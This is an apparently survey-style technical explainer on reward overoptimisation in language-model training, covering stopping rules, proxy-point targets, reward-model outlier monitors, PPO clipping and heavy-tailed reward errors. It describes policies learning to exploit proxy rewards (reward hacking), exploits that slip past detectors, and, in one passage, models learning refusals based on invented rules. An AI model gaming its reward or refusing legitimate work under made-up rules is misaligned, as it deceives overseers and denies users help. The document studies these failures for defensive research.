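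For example, suppose the proxy's arrow has length 1 and θ is at most 30°. The threshold is then sin 30°, or 0.5. Away from the faces, the policy gains 1 unit of proxy reward per unit of distance. If it hits a face and the path turns to 50° from the proxy's arrow, the gain falls to cos 50°, about 0.64, and training continues. This is safe because the true reward's arrow is at most 80° from the path, so true reward is still rising. If the next face turns the path to 70° from the proxy's arrow, the gain falls to about 0.34 and training stops. The true reward's arrow could now be as much as 100° from the path, so further training could lower true reward. But it could also be as little as 40° away, in which case stopping gives up a real improvement.

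Karwowski and colleagues prove that the threshold is exact. If the gain is below it, at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy would fall; otherwise none would. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, as in an idealised version of the training algorithm, the rule also stops at the policy with the highest worst-case true reward in the run. If this ratio sometimes increases, the rule may stop at a worse policy, but it still prevents the true reward from falling.

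### What the guarantee costs

The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and random worlds of up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random rewards, used the first as the true reward, and made progressively worse proxies by mixing in more of the second. They then varied how strongly the policy maximised each proxy. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the stopping rule, and it never fell with the rule. The researchers had constructed both rewards, so they could give the rule the correct θ.

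Stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, but losses varied widely between runs. In the random worlds, the median loss was about 0.1%, while in the cliff environment a quarter of runs lost more than 71%. The rule increased the true reward in some runs, but it could not help in about four-fifths of them because the true reward would not have fallen anyway.

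Even when true reward fell, stopping early often lost more of it than it saved. The researchers' fitted line for those runs implies that the rule breaks even only when the fall is about a fifth of the full range of true reward, though the runs are widely scattered around the line. Losses were smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

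The guarantee also depends on not underestimating θ. If the estimate is too high, training stops too soon, but the true reward still never falls. If it is too low, the true reward can in the worst case fall as much as it would with no stopping rule. In the example above, an estimate of 15° would lower the threshold to 0.26. Training would then continue along the second face, where the gain is 0.34, even if the true reward was falling.

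Applying the rule to a language model would be very hard. Each state is the text so far, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens. The occupancy measure has an entry for every pairing of a text with a possible next token. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples, but warn that this may take substantial resources and give noisy estimates. The size of the proxy reward also depends on the reward model's scores for all those texts, almost all of which are gibberish.

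Estimating θ may be even harder. Karwowski and colleagues propose estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. But θ also depends on errors on gibberish, and people's comparisons of ordinary responses provide little information about those. A cautious upper limit on θ might have to be close to 90°, which would make the rule stop training almost immediately.

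### Stopping at a reward value

Moskovitz and colleagues took a more practical approach. They found the proxy reward at which quality peaked, which they call the proxy point, then trained the policy to reach that value and stay there.

The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic scores as proxies. One measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other checked whether the model's reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. An average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety, rather than human judgment, stood in for the true reward. As each proxy increased, this average first rose and then fell. The best values for the two proxies together differed from the best values found by training on each one alone.

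Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both proxies at their proxy points. During training, the algorithm raises a proxy's weight when its score is too low and lowers it, even below zero, when the score is too high. With one proxy, the ideal solution is the optimum under a KL penalty whose coefficient, β, is set to produce the target reward. The method did better than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. A simpler version that maximised the proxies up to a cap was less stable and did not do as well.

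The targets had to be fairly accurate. Quality levelled off below its best value when they were 10% too low, and it fell when they were 10% too high because the policy kept maximising the proxies after they had stopped being useful. Finding the targets took ten earlier runs, although the researchers also developed a search that finds them during a single longer run. Dai and colleagues, who used proxy points with a learned reward model, repeated the calibration several times and kept the most cautious value. Every version of the method requires some measurement of the true reward.

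A target for average reward also does not restrict how the policy reaches it. The policy could exploit the proxy on some prompts and do poorly on others. Keeping the policy close to the original model makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### Warning signs inside the reward model

The reward model's internal representations might help detect overoptimisation without measuring true reward. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training encourages the list to keep only information that helps predict people's preferences. When the lists are treated as points in a space, those for overoptimised responses tend to lie far from those for the starting model's responses.

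The Cluster Separation Index turns this into a single number. It groups the policy's responses into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model, multiplies that distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and adds up the results. In one run with an ordinary reward model, where InfoRM served only as a monitor, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues propose stopping when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. A steady rise would never trigger this rule, however large the total increase, because each change would be close to the average.

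In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) replace the index with the share of responses that are statistical outliers. They measure each response's distance from the starting model's responses, allowing for how much those responses normally vary in each direction. They flag a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. This measure can detect a slow rise as well as a sudden jump. In their tests, stopping on this signal gave better policies than training with an ordinary reward model did, with or without a KL penalty.

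The two signals share some weaknesses. In the first study, outliers inside an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to overoptimised responses, so developers need to train the special kind. The warning also came with some delay. The researchers identified overoptimised responses by asking GPT-4 to look for excessive caution, departures from what the user wanted, and repetitive or meaningless text. This shows that the signal works for those failures, but not that it would catch a fluent exploit of some other kind. If the starting model already used an exploit regularly, responses that used it would not be outliers.

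*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) looks for exploits before the main training run. One model searches for ways to fool the reward model, and a second learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. During the main run, the second model reduces the reward for suspicious responses, so training can continue. The protection is limited by which exploits the first model finds and how well the second generalises from them.

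### Resuming a stopped run

A deployed checkpoint will not get worse if nobody trains it further. But stopping does not fix the proxy, so if training resumes, it will reward the policy for exploiting the proxy just as before. In *ARMOR*, for example, the policy collapsed onto shortcuts when training restarted from an earlier run's best checkpoint, even with moderate KL penalties.

Moskovitz and colleagues took settings tuned for 128,000 training steps and trained for three times as long. Their method, which holds the proxies at fixed targets, was more stable than ordinary PPO. Unlike a stopping step chosen in advance, the targets restrain the policy for as long as training lasts.

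Stopping therefore only delays overoptimization when it is a one-off choice of checkpoint. If Karwowski and colleagues' rule stays in force and has a correct limit on θ, anyone who resumes training with the same proxy must stop again immediately, because the next step still fails the test. Under the conditions of the theorem, this prevents true reward from falling.

Training can safely go further if the proxy improves. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that uses a resource-intensive source of true reward each time the stopping rule applies. The source provides a better proxy and a smaller limit on θ, and training continues until the rule applies again. They prove that the procedure eventually reaches the best policy for the true reward, provided the source can keep reducing the limit towards zero.

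If the measure used to decide when to stop also fails to detect the failure, training may not stop at all. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a developer who chose checkpoints by the gold model's score would have kept training as refusals based on invented rules became more common, then picked a late checkpoint that often refused this way.

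## PPO clipping and reference models that move

Stopping rules and KL penalties both depend on how far the policy has moved since training began. PPO clipping instead restrains how much the policy changes from one batch of responses to the next.

PPO makes several updates from each batch of data before discarding it and collecting another. Reusing the batch saves computing, but the batch shows what worked for the policy that generated it, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated updates on the same data often change a policy so much that they ruin it, and they introduced clipping to prevent this.

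### The clipped objective

For each token in the batch, PPO calculates a probability ratio:

r = (current policy's probability of the token) / (last policy's probability of the token)

The last policy is the one that generated the batch. PPO also estimates the token's advantage, A, which is positive if the token led to a better result than expected and negative if it led to a worse one. It then maximises the average, over all tokens in the batch, of

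min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function leaves r alone inside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearest edge. Schulman and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2, which gives a band from 0.8 to 1.2. Every ratio is 1 at the start of a round, and what happens next depends on the advantage and the ratio:

- Positive advantage, ratio inside the band. The objective is r · A, so training raises the token's probability.
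- Positive advantage, ratio outside the band. Above 1.2, the objective stays at 1.2 · A, so raising the probability further gains nothing. Below 0.8, the objective is still r · A, and training pushes the probability back up.
- Negative advantage, ratio inside the band. The objective is again r · A, but A is now negative, so training lowers the token's probability.
- Negative advantage, ratio outside the band. Below 0.8, the objective stays at 0.8 · A, so lowering the probability further gains nothing. Above 1.2, training still pushes the probability down.

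The minimum in the formula lets training reverse changes that moved a token's probability the wrong way. An update aimed at other tokens can push a good token's probability ratio below the band, and without the minimum, that token's term would have no gradient to raise it again. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that training without the minimum failed on all of its simulated robot tasks.

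The reference model is not in the clipping formula. The ratio's denominator is the probability under the last policy, which PPO replaces after every round. Even within a round, the ratio can leave the band, because clipping only removes the incentive to move it further out.

### How small changes compound

Even if clipping kept every ratio inside the band, a token's probability could rise by a factor of 1.2 in each round, which compounds to a factor of about 38 after 20 rounds and 9,100 after 50. A token with a probability of one in a million under the reference model could become almost certain after 76 rounds.

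The probability of a whole response can change much faster than that of a single token, because it is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 100-token response becomes 1.2 times as likely in one round, the response becomes 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, times as likely. For example, if each token starts with a probability of 0.8, the policy produces that exact response about once in 5 billion attempts. Raising each probability to 0.96 keeps every token's ratio within the band, but the policy now produces the response about once in 59 attempts.

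Probabilities must sum to one, so a policy cannot do this for all responses at once, and the average change is much smaller. In the first round of training on a simulated hopping robot, Schulman and colleagues found that the clipped objective was highest at a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats from the last policy. But small changes in the same direction add up quickly, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Fifty such rounds in the same direction would produce a divergence of roughly 50² × 0.02, or 50 nats, rather than the 1 nat found by adding up the individual divergences. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the quadratic growth in their runs without a KL penalty to each step starting from the policy that the previous step produced.

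So even perfect clipping would not prevent an exploit. It would only set a minimum number of rounds before the exploit could become common.

### Why ratios leave the band

Clipping doesn't always keep the ratios within the clipping range. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that the first update in each round is the same with or without clipping, because every ratio starts at 1. A large first update can therefore move a ratio well outside the range. If the ratio moved in the direction its advantage favours, the clipped objective has no gradient to bring it back.

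A token's ratio can also keep moving after it crosses the edge of the clipping band. All tokens share the network's parameters, so updates for tokens inside the band also change the probabilities of tokens outside it. Wang and colleagues prove that if the overall update direction favours a clipped token, a small enough step will push its ratio further out. In a million samples, they found that this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. An optimiser's momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones, can have the same effect.

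Ratios can go far outside the clipping band. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, Wang and colleagues recorded maximum ratios above 4 on every robot task, and on three tasks more than 30% of ratios were outside the band. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), Sun, Kurin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a band from 0.9 to 1.1 and a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. The ratios still ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48, and they grew without limit as the researchers increased the number of passes through each batch.

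These were small networks that controlled robots, but ratios also leave the band in language models. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping affected more tokens when training used older batches.

Clipping also doesn't constrain the probabilities of tokens that the last policy could have chosen but did not. Suppose the last policy gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the first appears in the batch. The new policy can keep the first at 50%, raise the second to almost 50% and reduce the third to almost nothing. The first token's ratio is still 1, so clipping has no effect, but the KL divergence, averaged over the last policy's choices, grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero. Wang and colleagues prove this for any policy with at least three possible actions.

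On average, though, PPO policies may change only a little. In well-tuned runs on a simulated humanoid robot, Engstrom and colleagues found that the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small while the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tracking KL divergence during training because it can reveal destructive changes that clipping didn't prevent. But the average can stay small even when the probabilities of a few tokens change a lot.

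Some methods limit the change in a single round more strictly. Wang and colleagues reversed the slope of the objective outside the band, so that training pulls a ratio back instead of only ceasing to push it away. In theory, a strong enough pull keeps every ratio inside. A related version that limits KL divergence received about 15% more reward than PPO on one walking task and 25% more on another. Sun and colleagues removed clipping entirely and stopped using a batch once the average distance of its ratios from 1 passed a threshold. Their method also did better than PPO on many robot tasks. These methods still measure change from the last policy, so the compounding calculation applies to them as well.

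### How much clipping contributes to stability

Engstrom and colleagues list nine details besides clipping in a standard PPO implementation, including rescaled rewards, a falling learning rate and a particular choice of starting weights. They trained agents with and without these details and with and without clipping. The table shows the average reward on three simulated robot tasks.

| Version of PPO | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
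|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and standard extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Tuned extras, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| Clipping, no extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |

The extras mattered at least as much as clipping. They also helped an older algorithm, trust region policy optimization, which puts a hard limit on the KL divergence between successive policies. Its reward on the Hopper task rose from 2,043 to 2,466, close to that of full PPO. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates the case when it describes PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from full PPO, because the two differed clearly on the Walker task. The survey also describes a study of 250,000 agents by Andrychowicz and colleagues, in which three extras accounted for most of the variation in results: normalised observations, the choice of starting weights and a falling learning rate.

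In other experiments, clipping seems essential. Schulman and colleagues scored each method on seven robot tasks, setting a random policy at 0 and the best result on each task at 1. Clipping with an ε of 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty against the last policy averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, partly because one task scored far below 0. Wang and colleagues found that training failed on all their tasks when they removed clipping or raised ε to 0.6.

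Differences in learning rate help reconcile these results. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned the version of PPO without clipping, they settled on learning rates about 5 to 7.5 times lower than for full PPO. The smaller updates probably supplied much of the restraint that clipping would have. Some restraint on each round seems necessary, but it can come from something other than clipping.

Clipping may also reduce overoptimization in language models. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's limit on each update makes the policy move away from its starting point much more slowly, which seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. They do not know why, but one possible reason is that a KL penalty favours the policy with the highest proxy reward at a given distance, while clipping only slows the policy's movement. They did not test this in a controlled comparison.

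### Newer clipping rules for language models

Much recent work on clipping aims to make language models better at mathematics and programming, where an automatic check of the final answer can supply the reward. Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a version of PPO that generates several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO uses the same clipping rule as PPO.

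*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses a side effect of clipping: the upper limit restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With an ε of 0.2, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping removes the incentive to go further. For a token at 90%, the limit would be 108%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never restricts its rise. In the project's first runs, the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, fell quickly, and responses to the same prompt became nearly identical.

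*DAPO* raises the upper edge of the clipping range to 1.28 but leaves the lower edge at 0.8, because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero and reduce variety further. The higher upper edge kept entropy higher. It also raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 36% to 38% when added to a version of GRPO that already ignored responses cut off for length. The complete method, with several other changes, reached 50%.

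Raising the upper clipping limit helps rare exploits as much as rare correct answers. If a token's probability can grow 1.28-fold per round, the token can become about 229,000 times as likely in 50 rounds, compared with 9,100 times at 1.2-fold. A one-in-a-million token could become almost certain after 56 rounds instead of 76. *DAPO* also drops the KL penalty, so no term in its objective limits the total distance from the reference model.

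*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, clips whole responses instead of tokens. The reward applies to the whole response, and the paper argues that the ratio should too. But the ratio for a long response can swing wildly when only a few tokens change, so GSPO corrects for length. As *HISPO* (2026) writes it out, the GSPO ratio for a response of T tokens is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

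s = (r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T)^(1/T)

This correction hides the total change. If s is 1.2 for a 100-token response, the response is 83 million times as likely as before. A narrower band reduces the problem, but the total change it allows still grows with length. If s is 1.001, a 100-token response becomes only 1.1 times as likely, while a 10,000-token response becomes about 22,000 times as likely. A single token can also change a lot without moving the mean much. If one token out of 100 becomes 1,000 times as likely and the rest stay the same, s is only 1.07.

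GSPO's main benefit seems to be stability. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that entropy falls most sharply under GRPO and is more stable under GSPO. GSPO uses its ratio both to determine when to clip and to weight each response to correct for the age of the batch. To separate these two uses, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with and without the weighting. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests the clipping matters more.

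Xi and colleagues studied training on old batches, where entropy falls quickly and training sometimes collapses. They attribute the fall in entropy to fixed clipping bounds. These bounds exclude many rare tokens with positive advantages, which would have made the policy more varied. They also let through too many rare tokens with negative advantages, and pushing these down makes the policy less varied. Tokens with negative advantages are also more numerous, partly because the model writes longer responses to difficult questions.

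Their method, BAPO, chooses new edges for every update. It starts both edges low and raises them in small steps until tokens with positive advantages contribute a target share of the objective. Raising the upper edge includes more rare tokens with positive advantages, and raising the lower edge excludes more with negative ones. BAPO did better than ordinary GRPO and a raised upper edge at every batch age the researchers tested. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with BAPO scored 87.1% on AIME 2024.

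DAPO, GSPO and BAPO all address unstable updates or loss of variety, and their ratios compare the policy with a recent version of itself. None of them stops a policy from gradually learning an exploit that the proxy keeps rewarding.

### Moving the reference model on purpose

Some methods penalize distance from a reference model but update the reference during training. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, periodic updates to the reference gave higher gold reward at the same KL divergence than any fixed reference did.

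Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the idea to DPO, IPO and a similar method called KTO. They call it the trust region approach. A soft update moves the reference model's parameters part of the way towards the policy's after every training step:

new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

A hard update copies the policy into the reference model after a fixed number of steps.

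The motivation for moving the reference model is that DPO's loss flattens as the policy's preference for the better response grows relative to the reference model's. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that training can then get stuck in a phase where both responses in each pair become less likely and probability moves to text outside the dataset. Copying the policy into the reference model resets the relative preference to zero, where the loss curves more strongly. Moving the reference model reduced the shift in probability to text outside the dataset for DPO and IPO in the small simulated task that Rafailov and colleagues had used to show it.

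Gorbatovski and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a comparison model on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after correcting for length.

| Method | Fixed reference | Soft updates, α = 0.8 | Hard updates every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
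| KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |

The researchers took the figures for fixed references from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so small differences mean little. The gains for DPO and IPO are too large to dismiss for that reason. DPO gained less when training started from a version of Llama 3 that already followed instructions, with its win rate rising from 40.3% to about 43%.

A separate test on dialogue used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and measured KL divergence from the original model. Near the original model, fixed and moving references gave similar quality. Further away, quality fell with fixed references, while moving references gave higher quality at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. GPT-4 scored the quality, so the test could have missed bad behaviour that GPT-4 also scores highly.

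Moving the reference model too quickly made Pythia worse at summarising Reddit posts. Replacing the reference every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO in 47.4% of comparisons and lost in 42.0%, but replacing it every 64 steps won only 30.4% and lost 59.6%. Soft updates with an α of 0.8 won 19.0% and lost 75.4%. The same α had worked well for Llama 3, so a speed that is safe for one model and dataset may be unsafe for another.

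At some of the better settings, the reference model did little to hold the policy near its starting point. With an α of 0.6, which worked well for Pythia, a policy moving at a steady pace stays less than two training steps ahead of its reference. How far it ends up from its starting point then depends mainly on how long training lasts. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that their updates relax the original limit on distance, but argue that this is harmless if quality improves.

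Periodically resetting the reference model can also make a KL penalty practical in long reinforcement learning runs. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes a project, ProRL, that took this approach. According to the paper, the resets solved the performance problem that had led others to drop the penalty, while the penalty helped prevent overfitting and kept long training stable.

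According to the paper, the form of the penalty also matters. A proper KL penalty pulls a response back with a strength of β · ln(π/ρ), where π is the policy's probability and ρ the reference model's, so the pull keeps growing as the policy makes the response more likely. In GRPO's usual form, the strength is β · (1 − ρ/π), which never exceeds β. When π/ρ is 1,000, the proper penalty's pull is 6.9β and GRPO's is just under β.

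The difference can determine whether an exploit takes over. In the earlier example, a worthless response starts at one in a million and scores 2 points above everything else. At β = 1, the proper penalty holds it to about 7 in a million. Under GRPO's form, the reward and the penalty balance only when the response makes up half of the output. ProRL used a form with the same pull as the proper penalty.

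### From a limit on distance to a limit on speed

A reset changes what even a proper penalty can prevent. With a fixed reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward / β) and rescales. Suppose training reaches that optimum, the developers make the result the new reference model, and training reaches the optimum again. The second period multiplies the probabilities by the same factor once more. After k periods,

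π_k(y) = ρ(y) · exp(k · r(y) / β) / Z

where ρ is the original reference model, r(y) is the proxy reward and Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the optimum for a single run with a penalty of β/k. Each period has a penalty of β, but the total restraint weakens with every reset and approaches zero if the resets continue.

At β = 1, each period multiplies the odds of the worthless response by e², or about 7.4. After one period its probability is about 7 in a million, and with a fixed reference model it would have stayed there however long training lasted. When the reference model moves, the response makes up about 55% of the output after seven periods and more than 99% after ten. Ten periods at β = 1 end at the same policy as one run at β = 0.1.

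A penalty for distance from a fixed reference model limits how far the trained model can move in total. If the reference is regularly reset to the current model, the penalty limits only the movement between resets. PPO clipping is similar to a reset after every round. The penalty can still prevent a sudden collapse between resets, which may be why resets help with stability. But if training and resets continue with the same proxy, the penalty only delays any exploit that the proxy rewards.

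After a reset, the penalty also protects whatever the policy has already learned. If an exploit has grown from one response in a million to one in ten, the new reference model also produces it in one response in ten, and the penalty now discourages changes that would make it rarer. This may help explain why moderate penalties failed in the *ARMOR* experiments, where the new reference model already used some shortcuts.

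Resets are safer if developers learn something new between periods. They could test the policy with a measure not used in training, and keep the old reference model if the policy fails. They could also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, as in the repeated rounds that Gao and colleagues analysed. An exploit that scored well in one period might then score badly in the next.

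## When reward errors have heavy tails

A policy can keep its KL divergence from a fixed reference model low while occasionally giving responses that the reference model would almost never give. How much reward it can gain from those responses depends on the size of the proxy reward's rarest errors.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward U of a response as the sum of its true reward V and an error X:

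U = V + X

The results depend on the tail of the error, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer among the reference model's responses. A tail is heavy if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, if X is the error, exp(a · t) · P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every a above zero. For example, the tail is heavy if P(X > t) is 1/t² and light if it is exp(−t). The normal distribution also has a light tail.

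### Four theorems

- Theorem 1. Let Q be a heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite mean. For any target M, however high, and any limit ε, however small, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε.
- Theorem 2. If Q is light-tailed, a limit on KL(P‖Q) also limits the mean of P. As the divergence shrinks to zero, the gain in the mean does too.
- Theorem 3. If the rewards of a reference model's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and ε there is a policy with an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.
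- Theorem 4. Suppose V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. As the penalty coefficient β falls to zero, the average true reward of the optimal policy rises without limit.

Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models, because a model that picks one token at a time can produce any distribution over complete responses. The proof multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on the response's reward, so the KL divergence between the resulting model and the reference model equals the divergence between their reward distributions.

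Suppose the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while the true reward is light-tailed. Some policies then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence (Theorem 3), but their average true reward ends up no higher than the reference model's (Theorem 2). Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to the failure of optimisation to increase true reward. True reward need not fall below its starting level, although it could if some of the rare responses were extremely harmful.

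### The price of an extreme error

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. The average error among responses above t is then 2t. A policy that gives such responses with probability 5/t, and otherwise copies the reference model, adds about 5/t × 2t = 10 to its expected reward, whatever the value of t. Its KL divergence is roughly

(5/t) · ln[(5/t) / (1/t²)] = (5/t) · ln(5t)

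At t = 1,000 the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.04 nats, and at t = 1,000,000 it is about 0.00007. The logarithm grows much more slowly than the probability shrinks, so the policy can make the divergence arbitrarily small by using rarer and larger errors. This doesn't work with lighter tails. The table shows the divergence needed to add 10 to the expected reward in the same way.

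| Chance of an error above t | Cost at t = 1,000 | Cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 0.04 nats | 0.00007 nats |
| exp(−t) | about 10 nats | about 10 nats |
| Normal, variance 1 | about 5,000 nats | about 5 million nats |

When the reward error has a heavy tail, no value of β makes the penalty outweigh the reward gained from the exploit, because β multiplies a divergence from the reference model that can be arbitrarily small. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum. The usual formula for the optimal policy also fails, because its normalising constant Z, the reference model's average of exp(reward / β), is infinite.

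Theorem 4 holds because the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the two factors act separately, so V rises as it would if the proxy had no errors. The errors add to the KL divergence but do not reduce the true reward.

This argument requires the average of exp(U/β) to be finite for every β. That is true of normal distributions, but not of every tail that fits the paper's definition of light. If the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), a gain of 10 requires about 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. At any β below 1, the gain is larger than the penalty, and the same holds for gains of any size. Theorem 4 therefore requires tails thinner than any exponential.

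### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorems show that these policies exist, but training may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward could grow too. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. In the example above, a run with a few million samples would probably produce a few errors above 1,000. An error above a million occurs once in a trillion responses, so the run would almost certainly produce none unless smaller exploits led towards one.

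They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β during the run. Once the policy reaches the target, it can still raise the proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme. It can stay at the target by exploiting less often or by letting the quality of its other responses fall. That loss of quality matters less when the proxy reward is already very large. This argument is informal, but it suggests that true reward could end up near the reference model's level.

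Putting an upper limit on the reward rules out unlimited gains, but the limit has to be low to help much. If the errors in the example stopped at 2,000, the policy at t = 1,000 would still gain about 7.5 for 0.04 nats. Limiting the reward can also do harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge losses if its reward ignored them. One practical way to limit rewards is to clamp the preference probabilities used to train the reward model.

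### The tails of two reward models

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores for random text looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for text generated by Llama. Starling's scores for random text were harder to interpret because they included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers gave more weight to the results on Llama's text because nobody would use a random token generator as a reference model.

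The researchers could learn little from samples of this size about responses rarer than one in tens of thousands, so they also ran an automatic search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama's probability of producing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in expected reward. A policy with the same KL divergence could instead restrict itself to the best-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

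This is good evidence that one particular exploit would move the model too far from the reference to be worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about exploits in general, because the search maximised the score without considering how probable the sequence was. A sequence with a lower score but a much higher probability under the reference model could be a more worthwhile exploit. The tests also measured proxy reward, not error. A light-tailed proxy suggests light-tailed errors, but large errors could in principle cancel large true rewards and leave the proxy light-tailed.

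### Light tails are not enough

If reward models have light tails, Theorem 4 seems to predict no overoptimization. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on true reward, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. For example, whatever makes a reward model overrate a response may also make the response worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

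They show with an example that dependence between the error and the true reward can cause trouble even when the error averages zero at every level of true reward. Let the true reward V be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4; otherwise there is no error. Almost all responses with very high proxy scores then have a true reward between −1 and 1, so selecting for higher scores cannot raise the average true reward much beyond 1.

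True reward can also fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each kind follow a normal distribution. Suppose right answers score higher on average, with means μ_right and μ_wrong, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, with standard deviations σ_right and σ_wrong. Best-of-n sampling first improves accuracy and then reduces it. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

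n = exp[ (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 · (σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, this happens at about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, it happens at about 7 samples.

A KL penalty has the same weakness. Multiplying each answer's probability by exp(reward / β) multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by

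exp[ (σ_wrong² − σ_right²) / (2β²) − (μ_right − μ_wrong) / β ]

With standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the multiplier is about 0.49 at β = 1, so wrong answers become rarer. At β = 0.1 it is about 74 million, and the optimal policy is almost always wrong, even though no error here is heavy-tailed. A large enough β prevents this failure, but finding a safe value requires knowing how the scores of right and wrong answers differ.

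### Newer measurements

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze how the tails of the reward errors affect best-of-n sampling when the true reward is bounded. If errors are independent of true reward, the average true reward of the selected response can keep rising as n grows when errors are normal. It levels off when errors have exponential tails, and eventually returns to the reference model's average when they have heavy tails. If errors vary most for bad responses, even normal errors can push the average true reward below the reference model's.

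They then measured the tails of 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, for a total of 65 model-task pairs. Each prompt had 32 responses from the same policy. They compared the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of responses with the accuracy of all responses, rather than looking only at the distribution of scores.

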